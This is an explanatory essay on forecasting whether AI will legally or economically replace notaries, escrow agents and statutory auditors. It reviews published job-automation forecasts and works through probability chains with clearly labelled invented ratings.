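Both sides could be right about trust intermediaries. A notary willing to take the risk could let AI draft every deed tomorrow, but only a legislature or a court can make a void contract valid, however much risk the buyer will accept. A company can sometimes move to a place with more permissive laws, but a house remains subject to the laws where it stands. Self-improving AI would therefore change a notary's legal position mainly by changing what legislators do. The AI Futures Project expects this, since it thinks superintelligent AI could help its owners influence bureaucracies and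 cut red tape.

### The argument for rapid change

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that companies exist partly because using markets is expensive, since someone has to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. AI agents could do much of this at very little cost, and they can negotiate with many sellers at once.

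Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already hire human agents, including real estate. A family that buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who do it every day, and an AI agent could make up for the family's inexperience by drawing on millions of past sales. Selling should be easier to delegate than buying, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout.

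The paper also predicts that AI agents will lower the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identity, which would directly affect escrow agents and notaries. Its evidence for this is thinner. The human intermediaries it discusses are mostly estate agents, brokers and headhunters, who find and compare options. Its remedies for impersonation include government digital identities and iris scans, which would need wide adoption and a trusted issuer. The paper says it is still contested who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes.

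The five economists are fairly cautious about the overall outcome. They leave superintelligence aside and note that many economists wrongly expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers. One of the five works for Amazon, which has a commercial interest in how AI agents shop.

In the published comment *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild distinguishes between AI agents that assist with a task and those that complete the transaction themselves, which matters for escrow. An agent that assists can be judged against what its user would have managed alone. Mistakes are more serious when the agent completes the transaction. A buyer loses an afternoon if the agent recommends the wrong house, but may lose the deposit if the agent releases it too early. Rothschild also thinks researchers should compare AI agents with real people,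 not with perfect ones. That comparison is fair, but it is hard to make for notaries without figures on how many impostors get past them.

Cheap AI agents may even create demand for trust intermediaries. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that people can create and shut down agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose and others may have little reason to trust its promises. Human societies often solve this problem by having an outside authority enforce agreements. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds that agents make contracting cheaper but bring new costs of verification and control. For example, if agents tripled the number of deals and half of all deals no longer needed an outside check, the number of checks would still rise by 50 per cent.

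### What do published forecasts measure?

Few published forecasts mention notaries or escrow agents, but several cover auditors and title examiners. The best-known is *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations. The estimated probability of computerisation was 99 per cent for title examiners, 98 per cent for bank tellers, and 94 per cent for accountants and auditors.

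These scores measure technical feasibility, and Frey and Osborne explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Tellers and accountants had nearly identical scores, but the number of American tellers has since fallen sharply, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and almost 1.6 million in 2024.

Newer studies measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), written partly by OpenAI researchers, counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. On the broadest measure, which includes software not yet built on top of the models, GPT-4 rated all of accountants' and auditors' tasks as exposed. Full exposure need not eliminate the profession, since even if every task took exactly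 half the time, employment would halve only if demand for the work stayed the same.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) scored occupations by how much people already use AI for the activities involved, based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, warned against reading a high score as a forecast of job losses. Chatbot conversations are also a poor guide to work that requires a licence.

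Forecasts differ even on whether employment in accounting and auditing will grow or shrink. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, lists accountants and auditors among the jobs expected to shrink most in number by 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast 5 per cent growth for the same occupation in the United States between 2024 and 2034. One forecast is global and the other American, but the gap also shows how uncertain demand for this work is.

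Some forecasts are too vague or too narrow to help. Curl and colleagues cite a lawyer's prediction that AI could "replace traditional lawyers by 2035", which does not specify what would count as replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity" for being too narrow. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but the question defines it by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

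| Forecast | Result | What it measures | Sense of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 99% for title examiners, 94% for accountants and auditors | Whether computers could do the job | AI does the tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | All of accountants' and auditors' tasks exposed, on the broadest measure | Whether AI could halve the time per task | AI does some of the tasks |
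| World Economic Forum (2025) | Among the largest falls by 2030 for accountants and auditors | Employers' expectations | Fewer people |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | +5% for accountants and auditors, 2024–34 | Projected employment | Fewer people |
| Metaculus question | 95% by 2040 | Exam performance | None directly |

None of these forecasts estimates whether the law will stop requiring a role or whether someone else will bear its liability.

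### A procedure in four steps

A forecaster can fill this gap as follows:

1. Name the role, the place, the sense of replacement, the date and the evidence that will settle the question. "AI will replace notaries" becomes "by the end of 2035, two private people can validly buy and sell a house in Germany without a human notary".
2. Find a reference class and use it to set a starting probability.
3. Rate each barrier that this sense of replacement has to overcome, assuming that the earlier ones have already fallen, and multiply the ratings.
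4. Compare the two results and adjust for evidence that neither has counted.

The place a forecast covers matters as much as its date. If each of the 50 American states independently had a 2 per cent chance of letting software notarize deeds by 2035, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). States copy each other and respond to the same events, so the true figure would probably be lower, though it would still be much higher than the chance for California alone.

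The second step relies on a small sample. None of the three earlier roles with high legal barriers lost a quarter of its jobs, but three cases are too few to show that the probability is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so zero out of three becomes one out of five, or 20 per cent.

### Multiplying the barriers

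Suppose the question is whether AI will legally replace a certain licensed checker by 2035. A forecaster gives the following invented probabilities:

| Condition | Each rated separately | Rated on the assumption that the law changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The law allows it | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Someone covers the losses | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| There is a way to settle disputes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
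| Lenders, registries and others accept the result | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All five | 10% | 21% |

The probabilities in the second column multiply to about 10 per cent, but that is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they almost certainly are not. A legislature that lets AI certify documents would probably require insurance and a complaints procedure in the same statute, and banks would find it easier to accept certificates that the law recognises. If a change in the law raises each of the last three probabilities to 0.9, the result rises to about 21 per cent.

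The two columns are consistent. If the chance of loss cover is 90 per cent with the legal change and about 61 per cent without it, the overall chance is 70 per cent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.61). Multiplying by the overall figure is a mistake when the calculation already assumes that the law changes.

In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Multiplying a 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance of the nomination. Trump's win doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, and so has a better than even chance at the sixth. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

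Multiplying the probabilities can also make a forecast too low, because it leaves out alternative routes. Parliament might abolish the requirement, as Sweden did with audits for small companies. If that had an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one route succeeds would be about 29 per cent. A forecast can also be too high because it leaves out a condition. The Swedish land trial failed because of a signature requirement, even though the software worked and the banks were willing.

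In this example, better AI has little direct effect. Raising its ability from 0.95 to 1 raises the result from 21 to 22 per cent. But if better AI also made legislators more willing to change the law, and the chance of legal change rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the result would be 36 per cent. Much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is about how strongly AI's ability affects the chance of legal change.

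### A German notary

The three forecasts that follow all run to the end of 2035, and their ratings are invented to show the method.

A forecast about German notaries should estimate the probability that a couple will be able to buy a house without one. Because this is a question about the law and not employment, the twelve early blockchain projects are a better reference class than the earlier job forecasts. None of the projects removed a legal requirement, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent. This is only a rough starting point because several of the projects never tried to remove a legal requirement.

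The forecast depends mostly on the legal barrier. Germany let founders form companies by video but kept the notary, and Sweden has debated a much smaller change for 24 years. A rating of 0.04 for this barrier seems reasonable over nine years. If the law did change, the other barriers would be low, with ratings of 0.95 each for ability, loss cover and disputes, and 0.9 for acceptance by banks. Multiplying the ratings gives about 3 per cent. A forecaster might settle on 4 per cent to allow for routes nobody has thought of.

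### A Californian escrow agent

AI is more likely to change how many people an escrow company employs than to change the law, because the company can keep its licence and let AI agents handle most of each file. The question to forecast is whether Californian escrow companies will employ at least a quarter fewer people than in 2026.

Three of the five earlier roles with low legal barriers lost that many jobs, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 57 per cent. The law reserves escrow for licensed companies but does not reserve most of the work their employees do, so the comparison is reasonable.

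This forecast depends on its own chain of four conditions, with their probabilities in brackets. AI agents must be able to handle ordinary files (0.95), most companies must use them (0.85), and the time staff spend on each sale must fall by at least 40 per cent (0.65). The number of sales must also rise by less than 25 per cent (0.75), because a 25 per cent rise combined with a 40 per cent cut in time per sale would reduce staff by exactly a quarter (0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75). Multiplying the four probabilities gives 39 per cent.

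The last condition has nothing to do with AI. If mortgage rates fell and house sales recovered strongly, escrow companies could keep most of their staff even if each file took far less work. A question about employees per sale would avoid this problem, and the chain would then give 52 per cent.

The two estimates for total jobs, 57 and 39 per cent, average 48 per cent. Doma's experience suggests a lower forecast, because its fast approvals still left its staff with plenty of other work. Today's AI agents can do more of that work than Doma's algorithm could, so the forecast should be only slightly lower, at 45 per cent.

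### A statutory auditor

Whether EU audit firms will employ a quarter fewer auditors depends on how much work clients and regulators demand. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of cutting the hours needed for a given amount of audit work by a fifth, a 40 per cent chance of cutting them by two fifths, and a 20 per cent chance of cutting them by three fifths.

| Cut in hours | Probability | Staff if demand grows 10% | Staff if demand grows 30% |
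|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | −12% | +4% |
| 40% | 0.4 | −34% | −22% |
| 60% | 0.2 | −56% | −48% |

If demand grows by 10 per cent, employment falls by at least a quarter in the last two cases, which together have a probability of 60 per cent. If demand grows by 30 per cent, employment falls that much only in the last case, which has a probability of 20 per cent. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the overall probability that employment falls by at least a quarter is 40 per cent.

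Faster growth is plausible because people test more when testing costs less, and someone has to investigate what the software finds. Demand for radiologists also rose despite AI. The three earlier roles with high legal barriers give a starting probability of 20 per cent, so a forecaster might settle on 30 per cent, halfway between that and 40 per cent.

The chance that EU law will allow an audit report without a human signature is much lower. The EU would have to amend its directive, member states would then have to change their own laws, and governments have little reason to hurry after the Wirecard fraud.

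| Invented forecasts for the end of 2035 | AI does most routine checking and drafting | At least a quarter fewer people | Law no longer reserves the role | Someone else bears most of the liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German notary | 85% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Californian escrow agent | 90% | 45% | 3% | 5% |
| Statutory auditor in the EU | 85% | 30% | 3% | 3% |

The figures in the first and last columns are rougher judgments. AI is unlikely to reduce the number of notaries by a quarter, because the German state decides how many it needs and some districts already have too few. Notaries' office staff are at greater risk of being replaced.

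### Which events should change the forecast?

A useful sign is one that is much more likely if replacement is coming than if it is not. For each barrier, there is also a similar-looking event that should hardly change the forecast:

| Barrier | Strong sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | In an independent test with planted errors, AI misses fewer than professionals do | AI passes a professional exam |
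| Legal | A law lets AI certify documents without a named human | A ministry announces a pilot |
| Liability | An insurer covers AI work that no licensed person has signed, up to the full price of a house | A supplier offers to refund its fee |
| Disputes | A court enforces a decision made by AI alone | An arbitrator issues an award that AI drafted |
| Coordination | Large lenders accept titles certified by AI without any other guarantee | Most firms in a survey say they use AI |

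The insurance sign is especially informative because an insurer loses money if it is wrong. Suppose the forecast that AI will legally replace a certain checker is 20 per cent. Suppose also that an insurer offers such cover by 2030 in half of the futures that end in replacement and a tenth of those that don't. Out of 100 possible futures, an insurer then offers cover in 10 of the 20 that end in replacement and 8 of the other 80. If such a policy appears by 2030, the forecast should rise to 10 in 18, or 56 per cent. If none does, it should fall to 10 in 82, or about 12 per cent.

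A pilot is much weaker evidence. If companies would announce one in 90 per cent of cases where replacement follows and 80 per cent of cases where it does not, an announcement should raise a 20 per cent forecast of replacement to only 22 per cent. The terms of an insurance policy also matter, because one that covers unsigned work but excludes errors repeated across many files would leave out the most expensive risk.

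Prices and staffing can show change before the law does. A lasting fall in escrow fees or in hours per audit would suggest that AI is doing more than helping with e-mails. Such a fall would be evidence of replacement in the first two senses, but only weak evidence of it in the other two.

The legal signs can also reverse. Arizona and Utah both relaxed their rules on who may own law firms or provide legal services. Curl and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2025 the number of authorised providers rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah, where the state's supreme court tightened the requirements. Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints in total. Lawyers and business groups had petitioned the courts in both states to limit the experiments, so a good safety record may not be enough to keep a reform in place.
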